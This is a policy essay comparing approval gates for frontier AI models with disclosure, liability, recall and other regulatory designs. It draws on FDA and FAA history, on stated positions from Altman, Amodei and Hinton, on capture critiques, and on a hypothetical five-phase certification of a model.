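# The case for approval gates in frontier AI regulation, compared with other designs

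## What is an approval gate, and what are the alternatives?

An approval gate is a point in a product's development or sale that a company may not pass until a regulator has reviewed test evidence and given approval. American drug companies and aircraft makers have faced such gates for decades. Since 2023, some AI executives, researchers and legislators have proposed them for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The gates would bind the developer, the company that trains the model, more than the firms and people who build on it or use it.

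### Frontier models and their dangers

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets through training. In pretraining, the long and costly first stage, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights so that it predicts the data better. Later training uses sample answers, ratings and tasks with checkable results to teach the model to follow instructions and carry out work. Staff, and sometimes outsiders, then test what the model can do and how easily its safeguards fail. By this time, employees may already be using the model in the company's own work, which is called internal deployment. The last stage is public release. Some developers keep the weights and sell access over the internet, while others irreversibly release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

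A law on frontier models must specify which models it covers. Legislators often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A covered model is any model that meets the law's test, whether or not that test uses compute.

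*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approval regulation of AI, lists harms that models were already causing, including racial stereotyping, fake pornography and more convincing scams. Its case for gates rests on larger harms: help with biological weapons, new military capabilities in hostile hands, and models that people can no longer control. Theft matters here because a trained model's weights amount to a single computer file, and a foreign state that copies the file gets the model without paying to train it. The proposal also argues that competition gives nobody enough reason to pay for caution, because most of the people a large accident would hurt are neither the developer nor its customers. This is a good argument for some kind of regulation, but not for gates in particular, since a heavy tax or strict liability would also address the problem.

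### Testing joined to a veto

Most of this debate relies on the definition of approval regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024). Under that definition, a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking some later step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether to allow or veto all or part of that step.

An approval gate requires both a veto over market entry and testing of the product. Carpenter (2024) points out in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that governments everywhere make entry to a trade depend on a fee, a form or an examination. A fee alone isn't enough, because a city that withholds a market stall until the trader pays can keep the trader out but learns nothing about the food. Other rules provide testing without a veto. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects food but, for the most part,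 doesn't decide which foods may go on sale. Biden's order made developers of certain models report test results to the government but let them decide whether to release the models.

The required experiments and the official decision strengthen each other. The regulator needs particular results before it can approve a product, so it can insist on how the firm produces them. It probably also sets a higher bar for launch than the firm would set for itself, which gives the firm reason to test more. A firm with more products on the way also has reason to be honest, since the same officials will judge its next application. All of this bears on information asymmetry, where the developer knows more about a model's dangers than the regulator or the public does. The arrangement also means that most of a gate's cost comes from the experiments, and comparatively little from the official decision.

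Carpenter and Ezell decline to judge whether approval regulation is the best policy even for medicines, and they think the conditions for it may not yet exist in frontier AI. Their definition is useful partly because it describes the mechanism without advocating it, so people who oppose approval regulation can use it too.

### How the FDA approves a drug

The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section bars anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* describes an earlier gate. After laboratory and animal tests, a company must get the FDA's permission to test the drug on people, through an investigational new drug application.

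Human trials grow in stages. By the FDA's figures, Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 people, Phase 2 a few dozen to about 300, and Phase 3 several hundred to about 3,000. Phase 1 tests for basic toxicity, usually in people without the disease, and the later phases test safety and effectiveness in patients. The company and the FDA commonly meet before the company files its new drug application, the formal request to sell the drug.

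That application must include reports on all studies, the data and analyses, the proposed label, and any results from abroad. The agency takes up to 60 days to decide whether it is complete enough to review. If it is, the review team has 6 to 10 months, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. A medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, and a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented, altered or withheld data, and the agency also inspects the factory. A senior official then decides whether to approve the drug. If the answer is no, or not yet, the company receives a "complete response letter" with the reasons, and it can correct the faults, ask for a hearing or withdraw the application.

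When the FDA calls a drug "safe", it means that the benefits appear to outweigh the known risks for the proposed use, so an approved drug can still cause harm. A regulator of frontier models would need some equivalent of both the file and the standard. The file could be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The standard is harder to adapt because a general-purpose model, unlike a drug, does not come with a proposed use.

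### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves types of aircraft, and its procedure differs from drug review in one way that AI proposals have adopted. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases.

The manufacturer first briefs the FAA on the aircraft and applies for a type certificate, which is the approval of a design. The FAA then sets the certification basis, the rules that the design must meet, and can add special conditions for novel features. In the third phase, the manufacturer drafts certification plans, which state the test, analysis, inspection or simulation that will show compliance with each rule. The FAA evaluates these plans and decides what will count as passing. While the manufacturer builds, the agency audits its factory and quality controls. Inspectors then check that the prototype conforms to the design,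 and the FAA issues an authorization for its own inspections and oversees flight tests. Once it has verified that the design meets every requirement, the agency issues the type certificate. The seventh phase ends with a separate production certificate, which permits mass manufacture.

The two sides therefore agree on the tests before testing begins, and they can write new ones for an unfamiliar machine. *Certified Safe* bases its five-phase certification of AI models on this process.

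The FAA estimates that certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years, and an amended type usually three to five. The agency delegates some of the checking to authorized staff at the manufacturers, under its oversight, and rejects the claim that this lets companies certify themselves.

*Certified Safe* (2024) calls the FAA's certification process remarkably successful and counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed a good deal to that record, so it doesn't measure the effect of certification alone. The count leaves out the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the plane in March 2017 after about five years of work, so even a long, well-staffed review by experts can miss a fatal flaw.

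### From seizing drugs to approving them

The FDA did not begin with a veto over medicines. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 prohibited adulterated and misbranded drugs, but a company needed no permission to sell a new one. The government could seize offending goods and prosecute the seller, and a lawyer later told the U.S. Supreme Court that the act contained no other sanctions. (Vaccines were an exception. A 1902 law had already given them something like a gate.)

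In 1937 a Tennessee firm, S.E. Massengill, began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against streptococcal infections. Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the firm's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The firm's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, and the company sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists went looking for the bottles and, with local officials, recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA could act only because the label said "elixir", which implied alcohol, and the product contained none; it would have been legal to sell the same mixture as a "solution".

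Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The agency had two months to approve the application, reject it or ask for more evidence. If it did nothing, the application took effect automatically.

The next change came in 1962, after Senate hearings on the drug industry and after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Congress required proof that a drug works as well as proof that it is safe, and tightened control of trials, according to *Part III* of the FDA's official history. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in 1973 that the amended law also required the agency's affirmative approval, whereas applications had previously taken effect automatically unless the agency issued an order against them.

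Advocates of approval gates for AI like this history, and it partly supports them. The elixir case is better evidence for compulsory testing than for a veto. As Ballentine notes, a few simple animal tests would have exposed the poison, and it is hard to believe that Massengill would have shipped the drug after seeing the results. A veto adds something to compulsory testing when a company wants to sell despite worrying results, or is reassured by results that would not reassure an outsider. Thalidomide is closer to such a case. The drug was already on sale in other countries when the FDA refused to approve it, using its 1938 powers, before the stronger law existed.

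### The other designs

Most of the alternatives to a gate have already been used somewhere. Biden's order was a disclosure rule. The European Union's AI Act requires an assessment before certain high-risk systems go into use, which in many cases the company can carry out itself. Bank examiners supervise whole institutions continuously. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests frontier models and could run compulsory tests. Under a system of testing without a veto, developers would be legally required to submit models to a body like CAISI but would still decide whether to release them.

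The table gives each design in its plain form. Actual laws often blend them.

| Design | When the state acts | Who must prove what | If the regulator stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate, for comparison | Before training, release or another set step | The developer must show that the model meets the standard for that step | The model waits, unless the law sets a deadline after which it may proceed, as in 1938 |
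| Disclosure | When a report is due, and later if it is missing or false | The developer must report truthfully, and need not show that the model is safe | Release goes ahead |
| Registration | When a developer or model enters the scope of the law | The developer must say who it is and what it is building | Work goes ahead |
| Testing without a veto | Usually before release | The developer must hand over the model, and government testers must find the dangers | The developer decides |
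| Self-assessed conformity | When it writes the standards, and later if it checks the paperwork | The developer must document, on its own judgment, that it meets the standards | Release goes ahead |
| Liability | After harm, through the courts | The injured person must prove harm and its cause, and often fault as well | Victims can still sue |
| Company supervision | Continuously | The company must show that its management of risk is sound, model by model or not | The company carries on |
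| Recall | After release, once a danger comes to light | The regulator must usually show that the product is dangerous or unlawful | The product stays in use |

People tend to overlook the last column. Agencies are often short of staff, and those that can't keep up will often not respond in time. Under almost every alternative, the developer can then release the model, but a gate of the 1962 kind blocks release until the agency approves it. Whether it is worse to wrongly release a model or wrongly delay one depends on how dangerous the models are and how much good they would do in the meantime. An AI law that gave officials thirty days to object, and allowed release on the thirty-first, would look like approval regulation but work like disclosure when officials were too busy to respond.

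Recall is the alternative closest to an approval gate. *Certified Safe* argues that a regulator able to force recalls is effectively an approval regulator, because it controls release decisions in practice. This seems too strong, since a recall power does not require testing before release, which is half of the definition of an approval gate. Officials must also notice a danger before they can order a recall, and an open-weight model cannot be recalled once others have copies. Experience with drugs also suggests that a regulator has less power over a company once the product is on sale. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that the FDA's ability to act and its record of success both drop significantly at that point. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled 26 of the 85 commitments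 to further research that came with approval.

These designs can be combined. The FDA runs a gate, but it also inspects factories, collects reports of side effects, revises labels and can take a drug off the market, and drug companies remain liable in court for harm from products it has approved. Carpenter and Ezell observe that approval regulation coexists with other forms of control in many fields, not always smoothly, and that a good case for one form does not rule out another. So showing that liability is useful, or that disclosure costs little, barely affects the case for gates. Advocates of gates have to show that a gate adds something to the other controls. For a developer that already publishes its test results, submits its models to CAISI and pays for the damage they do, a gate changes what happens in two situations: when officials read the evidence as a reason to wait and the developer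 would have gone ahead, and when the prospect of a refusal makes the developer run a test it would otherwise have skipped.

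## Who has called for approval gates, and why are some of them distrusted?

In 2024 *Certified Safe* listed prominent supporters of approval regulation for frontier AI, including Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Dario Amodei, chief executive of its rival Anthropic; Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organization RAND; the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus; and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. The report concedes that some of the proposals, including some from Congress, are not strictly approval schemes.

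Much of the confusion comes from the word "license". A regulator that licenses a company decides whether the company is fit to build powerful models. The company can then release one model after another without asking again, unless the regulator takes the license away. An approval gate requires a new decision for each model. So an executive who calls for licensing may want something much lighter than drug approval, or may be using the word loosely to mean an approval gate like the one for drugs.

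### Altman's testimony

Altman gave the best-known endorsement of approval gates on May 16, 2023, before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses how they would regulate AI, Altman said he would start with an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. That license would apply to the company, but Altman also wanted specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, and audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency, according to a clip reposted by HygoNews. This would be a true approval gate if the agency could refuse a model that failed. Elsewhere in the hearing, Altman spoke of a "combination of licensing or registration requirements", as SiliconANGLE (2023)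 reported, and registration alone would not stop a company from deploying a model.

Altman took a softer position in writing five weeks later. In *Questions for the Record* (2023), he supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. He wrote that licensed companies "could be required" to assess the risks before deployment and to adopt strong safeguards, but he did not say that an official must agree with the company's assessment. He compared licensing to the rules for air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. This comparison groups industries where regulators approve individual products with banking, where they mainly license firms.

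Kennedy had also asked for the list of tests, which Altman had promised to send, but the written reply described OpenAI's own process instead. That process sometimes set numerical targets, such as refusing a certain percentage of outputs in a risk category, and at other times relied on a broad judgment that the company understood the risks well enough. An internal safety board reviewed models with significantly new capabilities, but not models similar to those already on sale. The reply reasonably described how one company made decisions in 2023, but a regulator could not have used it to decide whether to approve a model.

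Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker still supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". The newsletter Understanding AI quoted this remark in *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* and judged that the licensing proposal wasn't ready.

Altman later moved away from the position in his 2023 testimony. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the evaluator in OpenAI's June 2026 policy blueprint cannot block deployment. In November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed agreed limits on how capable models may become, but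 OpenAI no longer supports a government veto, although people cite the 2023 testimony as evidence that it does.

### Researchers and senators

At the same hearing, Marcus asked for something closer to a gate: a safety review like the FDA's before wide deployment, followed by monitoring from an agency that could recall products. Microsoft published a policy blueprint that month proposing licensing for highly capable models and for the large data centers that run them. *Certified Safe* cites Matheny's testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Amodei thanks Matheny for comments on a draft of his June 2026 essay, so these endorsements are not fully independent of one another.

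In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a framework that would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a license, a company would need to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing and incident reporting. The framework did not clearly require the body to decide on each model.

The same senators' Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 was tougher in some respects. It would have set up a testing program at the Department of Energy and banned developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. A developer that handed over what the department asked for could still have deployed its system, however bad the test results. But the bill also required the department to draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight, which might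 have included a power to block deployment.

### What Amodei wants

Amodei's position has moved in the opposite direction from Altman's. *Certified Safe* counts him as a supporter because of testimony from July 2023. But he later said that Anthropic had concluded in 2023 and 2024 that transparency was the right approach at the time, meaning that developers should disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. The company later supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois.

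Amodei gives the reason in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, so a law written early would probably have regulated the wrong things. Anthropic had seen this with its own voluntary policies. A fixed list of requirements was likely to put 95% of the compliance work into items that turned out to matter very little, while leaving out some of the biggest sources of risk. This is a serious objection to writing a gate into law, though Amodei now wants the government to have the power to block models.

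By June 2026, Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments and banks. In the essay, he proposes modeling AI regulation on the FAA, with compulsory testing by a government agency or by private evaluators that the government authorizes and inspects. The government could then "block or deter" deployment of a model only if it posed unacceptable risks in one of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The proposal also calls for protection against political favoritism.

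So Amodei does want the government to be able to stop a model. It is less clear that he wanted a gate in June. The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) released alongside the essay treats the blocking power as an open question and sets out a range of options. In the main option, an agency reviews the developer's published documents and the independent evaluations, and looks for any of four violations:

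- The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's or the evaluator's own assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

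This is weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests. A new type of airliner cannot carry paying passengers until the FAA has certified it. Under the framework, a developer can deploy a finished model without waiting for an official's decision. The developer publishes its test results when it deploys the model, and the evaluator reviews a risk report that comes out every six months. The optional safeguards would narrow the agency's power further. One would make it go to court for every remedy. Another would bar it from acting on its own view of the risk, so an official who thought the evidence justified waiting could do nothing if the developer and the evaluator both disagreed. Lawmakers could combine the options into something stronger, and Anthropic suggests they might start with light requirements and tighten them later.

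Amodei went further on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which offers what he calls an early outline of legislation. He writes that the government should be able "to block both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that present an unacceptable risk (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Agencies, or organizations they license, would carry out mandatory testing. The outline also calls for a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or deploys one internally.

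The government would therefore hold the veto, which would also cover training and internal deployment. The June essay did not mention blocking those stages. This combines compulsory testing with a power to refuse, so it comes close to the full definition of approval regulation. The quoted sentence doesn't make clear whether a developer must wait for approval, as a drug company must, or may proceed until the government objects.

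In the June essay, Amodei also argues for faster and more flexible approval of medicines, which is somewhat in tension with all this. He thinks AI may soon produce more and better drugs than the FDA can handle, and he complains that a typical drug candidate spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline. His views are consistent in that he thinks AI models have become more dangerous while AI-designed drugs may become safer. Still, his description of the FDA is a fair warning of how slow and inflexible an approval agency can become when the products it reviews improve faster than its procedures.

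### Hinton's proposal

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that helped make modern AI possible, called for FDA-style approval on a podcast on October 6, 2026. He said that a company must convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, which takes a great deal of work and something like a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least that kind of requirement. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his remarks in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).

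Hinton had recently attended a closed briefing for American senators where the idea came up, according to *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 虎嗅网. He came away slightly more optimistic about politicians, but noted that senators who choose to attend such a briefing already worry about AI more than most. He does not want to stop AI, and doubts that anyone could. He wants developers to bear the burden of proof before release, whereas at present they release models and everyone else finds out what goes wrong.

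Hinton is calling for a true approval gate, and his is the plainest of the recent calls for one. But in these remarks he gives only an outline and doesn't say what a developer would have to prove about a model.

| Proposal | What a developer would need | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, spoken answers, May 2023 | A license for the company, and a pass on set tests for each model | License, with a gate if the agency judges the tests |
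| Altman, written answers, June 2023 | Registration, disclosure and a license, with risk assessments as a possible condition | License |
| Marcus, May 2023 | A safety review before wide deployment | Gate |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | A license that depends on good testing and risk management | License |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2025 | Participation in federal testing | Testing without a veto |
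| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Published tests and regular outside evaluation | Testing, with a power to intervene after violations |
| Hinton, October 2026 | Evidence that convinces a regulator before release | Gate |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Mandatory testing, and no government objection | Testing with a veto, and a gate if the model must wait |

Most people in the table want outside testing before release, but few have clearly asked for a model to wait until an official approves it. Public opinion is even less specific. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told Stanton that voters in the November 2026 midterms had sent a message that they were unhappy about AI. That message doesn't show which of these proposals, if any, they want.

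### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules or officials that should restrain it. He says Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which would drive startups and open-weight competitors out of business. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, describes the August exchange in which Sacks compared an AI regulator to the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. Sacks also objects to concentrating power, writing that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

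The accusation is older than Amodei's proposals. In 2023 the policy analysts Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer opposed both AI licensing and what they called an "FDA for algorithms", partly because established companies could use such a system to keep others out. By June 2026 the charge was so familiar that Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), predicted it when it announced Amodei's essay. *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University, said that the proposals could not be fully separated from Anthropic's commercial interests. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the November essay got a "chilly reception" outside the company.

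Some people who favor regulation also distrust Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supports much of what Amodei proposes, including preserving state laws and companies' liability in court. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he calls Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company speeds up the race it wants to slow. His criticism might lead a reader to fear that Anthropic will write rules no stricter than its own practices, rather than rules too strict for anyone else, as Sacks fears.

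### How a gate can favor established companies

An approval system can favor established companies even if every official is honest, and this kind of regulatory capture can happen in at least three ways.

The simplest is cost, because much of the work of getting approval costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. Hinton's figure for a drug is a billion dollars. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, so a billion dollars would be about 1.5% of it. For a company with revenue of $500 million a year, it would be two years' revenue. Approval of an AI model might cost far less, since it would not require years of trials on patients. But any fixed price would still be 130 times larger for the smaller company relative to its revenue.

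Experience also favors established companies. A company that has been through several reviews knows what the reviewers want, employs people who can supply it, and may have helped to design the tests. The reviewers also know the company and can rely on what they learned in earlier reviews. A newcomer has to learn all of this while its money runs out.

The last advantage goes to whoever applies first. Carpenter and several co-authors studied it in drug review in 2010. Patients are waiting for the first drug for a disease, so delay harms them and the regulator feels pressure to decide. When a fourth or fifth drug arrives, patients already have treatments and the regulator can take longer. This may be sensible for public health, but it also protects the companies that got there first. AI would probably work the same way, because once the public can use several approved models, officials lose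 little by making another one wait.

Kahn responds to Sacks that regulation and competition can go together, since San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000. This is true, though restaurants aren't a very good comparison. They need permission to open and are inspected afterward, but they don't have to submit a file to the city before changing the menu. Drugs and airliners are closer to what supporters of gates have in mind, and companies entering those industries face much higher costs.

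### Can the design protect newcomers?

In the August post that Sacks was answering, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and favor smaller ones. The framework does exempt most startups, which are far below its thresholds. It covers a developer only if its models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and the company either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research.

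A high threshold has two problems. An analysis in Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether exemptions based on revenue free them from compliance work. A company that hopes to grow has to prepare for the rules before they apply, and it would cross the threshold just as it became a serious competitor. A high threshold is also a safety problem, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, and a small company with an efficient training method might build something as dangerous as anything from Anthropic while staying below the threshold. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense. That would close the safety gap, but it would also apply the rules to some of the small companies the exemption was meant to spare.

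Subsidies avoid this dilemma because they can reduce a small developer's costs without exempting its models. A government could test models for free or pay part of a small applicant's bill. Anthropic's framework suggests public or pooled funding for evaluators, mainly so that they don't depend on the companies they judge. The same money could keep prices down for newcomers. Taxpayers or larger companies would have to pay, and a subsidy for testing wouldn't help with a startup's less visible losses while it waits for approval.

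User fees are charges that applicants pay to fund the agency's reviews. Drug companies pay them to the FDA, which can waive the application fee for a small company's first product. Fees can shorten the wait by paying for more reviewers, and an AI law could scale them to revenue. But a flat fee would add to the fixed costs that put small developers at a disadvantage. Capture in the older sense is also a risk, because an agency that depended on fees from a few developers might find it hard to reject their applications.

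None of these measures removes the advantage of being first, although a law could weaken it by setting the same deadlines for every applicant. I expect even a well-designed gate to favor established companies somewhat. How much that matters depends on how many companies could afford to build frontier models without a gate.

### Does a supporter's interest matter?

A supporter's interest in the outcome matters when people have to take the supporter's word for something. Amodei knows things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, and Anthropic sells those models, so a warning from him can be sincere, correct and good for business at once. He acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's warnings and its support for regulation have brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. The company also said in June that it would spend substantial money supporting its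 legislative proposals, which gives lawmakers good reason to get information from other sources as well.

An argument is different, because anyone can check it. In November, Amodei told readers not to trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk even if all the others behave well. Whether this is a good reason for binding rules doesn't depend on who gives it. Both a selfish company and a conscientious one tired of losing business to careless competitors would want rules that bind their rivals, so a company's support for such rules is little evidence of its motive.

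Anthropic has also accepted some delays that no law required. It postponed training its next model from November to January, and it waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones. These steps are some evidence of sincerity, though a two-month delay is modest for a company of its size.

Capture is also a poor explanation of who supports gates. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has no frontier company to protect. OpenAI would enjoy most of the same advantages as Anthropic under an approval system, yet it has moved away from a veto. The critics have interests too. Sacks and Gavin Baker, who attacked Amodei on the podcast Sacks co-hosts, are both technology investors.

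Self-interest is more likely to show up in the details of a bill than in the general case for one. Some details of Anthropic's framework are hard to reconcile with a plan to shut out competitors. Compliance would give a company no protection from lawsuits, states could keep stricter laws unless Congress passed a strong federal one, and the government could assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random. Other details suit Anthropic. For example, each developer would write its own safety framework, and Anthropic has had one for years. A legislator who suspects regulatory capture could keep the first group of provisions and have someone else write the standards.

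## Does model development have natural points for a gate?

*Certified Safe* argues that frontier models, like aircraft, go through distinct phases of design, production, testing, release and monitoring. Developers all follow roughly this order, so a regulator could put gates between the phases, as the FAA does, without making them reorder their work. The proposal covers each phase in turn, which makes its claim easier to check than most calls for an "FDA for AI".

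### One model's path through the five phases

The proposal describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration (FAIA) inside the Department of Energy, although another agency could do the same job. The FAIA would approve models themselves, not the products that other companies build on them.

Juniper is an invented language model that its developer plans to train with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the proposal's threshold for a covered model. The events in Juniper's story are also invented, but the procedure comes from the proposal.

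Ideation begins soon after the developer releases its previous model. Engineers choose changes to the design, the data and the training method, and they talk informally with the FAIA about which of Juniper's likely abilities they could later show to be safe. If a feature is new, both sides start working on ways to test it. The phase ends with a compute report, in which the developer states how many operations it plans to use. This gate only sorts projects by whether they meet the compute threshold. Most AI models fall below it and leave the process here, while Juniper goes on. The FAIA could also call in a model slightly below the threshold, or one with an unusual design.

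In the Before Training phase, the FAIA appoints a Board of independent machine learning experts, its own senior officials and inspectors, and any consultants the Board asks for. The Board decides how closely to watch the project based on the developer's experience and how unfamiliar the model is. The developer then files a Training Authorization Application, which covers Juniper's design, training schedule, expected abilities and protections. Once the Board has checked it, the FAIA issues a Training Authorization, which the developer needs before training can start. Juniper will pass 10²⁶ operations a fifth of the way through training, but the developer can't wait until then to apply, because the threshold applies to the planned total.

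Drug companies and aircraft makers spend long periods planning tests before they run them. Training a frontier model already takes months, so the developer and the regulator use the Training phase to plan Juniper's final tests. Meanwhile, the developer tests saved copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and compares the results with the forecasts in its application. Suppose Juniper matches the best existing models after about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, a third of the way through training, and looks likely to keep improving. *Certified Safe* gives almost exactly this case as a reason for the Board to pause training. After a smaller surprise, the developer would have to revise its forecasts and perhaps tighten security.

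The planning produces two documents. The Certification Basis, which is mainly the FAIA's work, lists everything Juniper must satisfy before release. The Project-Specific Certification Plan, mainly the developer's work, sets out the tests that will show it does. Both follow the FAA's own documents, which set very precise requirements. One rule requires a plane's emergency lights to stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and the Airbus A380 also had to meet 32 special conditions. If the checkpoints suggested that Juniper would be able to browse the web by itself, the FAIA might add a condition that it stay off pages that website owners have closed to automated visitors. The phase ends with a gate, which Juniper passes once the FAIA has accepted both documents and received the final version of the model. By then, the requirements, the tests and the exact model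 they apply to are settled.

The fourth phase, Compliance Showing and Finding, coincides with the period when developers already attack their own models to look for weaknesses. Juniper's developer runs the agreed tests, sends the results to the FAIA as they arrive, and explains how they meet each requirement. The FAIA has full access to the model, so it can repeat a sample of the tests, preferably without announcing which ones, and add its own.

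Suppose Juniper meets every requirement except that it becomes too helpful with dangerous biology when customers fine-tune it, or train it further on their own data. The developer could retrain Juniper and repeat a large share of the tests, or it could drop customer fine-tuning and ask for approval of a narrower release. According to the proposal, many developers would probably prefer the narrower release. When the Board is satisfied, the FAIA issues instructions for continued safety and a model deployment card, which states the conditions under which the developer may deploy Juniper. Any deployment outside those conditions is illegal.

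In the last phase, Post-Deployment, the developer and the FAIA periodically retest Juniper with the latest techniques. The developer reports incidents, and inspectors check that the promised safeguards are still running. The certificate doesn't expire, but the FAIA can suspend or revoke it. The proposal describes every phase as ending in a gate but gives none for this one, so the schematic has four gates, all before Juniper's release.

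Two of the four gates fit the existing work well. Starting a large training run commits a hundred million dollars or more, and every developer already makes the decision to release with some care. The gate between training and final testing is more artificial, since developers test throughout training and often respond to a bad result with more training. The proposal allows for some of this by letting developers submit the planning documents after training ends. Its conclusion that developers would not have to change any part of their process significantly is too optimistic. They could keep their work in the same order, but they would have to write and defend several long documents, and their forecasts would have legal consequences.

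### The pace of releases in 2026

*Certified Safe* assumed that developers release a new generation about every one to two years, citing OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, which came out in 2019, 2020 and 2023. Full generations still arrive at nearly that pace. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and was offering Gemini 4 models by December 3, 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

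The difference is that developers also release updated models between generations. The Apple news site 9to5Mac lists GPT-5.1 in November 2025, GPT-5.2 in December, then GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking two days later, GPT-5.5, and three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026. With GPT-6 Astra, that makes seven version numbers in about ten months, or an average of one every seven weeks, not counting smaller and more specialized variants. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and an upgrade, Fable 5.1, on September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 followed ten weeks later, on November 9.

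Companies choose their own version numbers, so outsiders can't use them to tell how much new training took place. If GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.6 were modest changes to one approved model, a regulator might have to review one major OpenAI model a year. If each was a new product, the regulator would have had seven reviews in those ten months, some of them overlapping. Whether the proposal's assumption about pace is nearly right or badly wrong therefore depends on how the law defines a new model.

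Release has also become harder to place at a single moment. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to business customers with what it calls Daybreak access, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users would get the model within days, and that its hacking ability met the level OpenAI labels Critical. With a model that capable, giving access to even a small first group of customers matters, and a law would have to specify whether the gate comes before the first customer or before the general public. A deployment card could list the stages separately and let the developer move from one to the next as evidence comes in.

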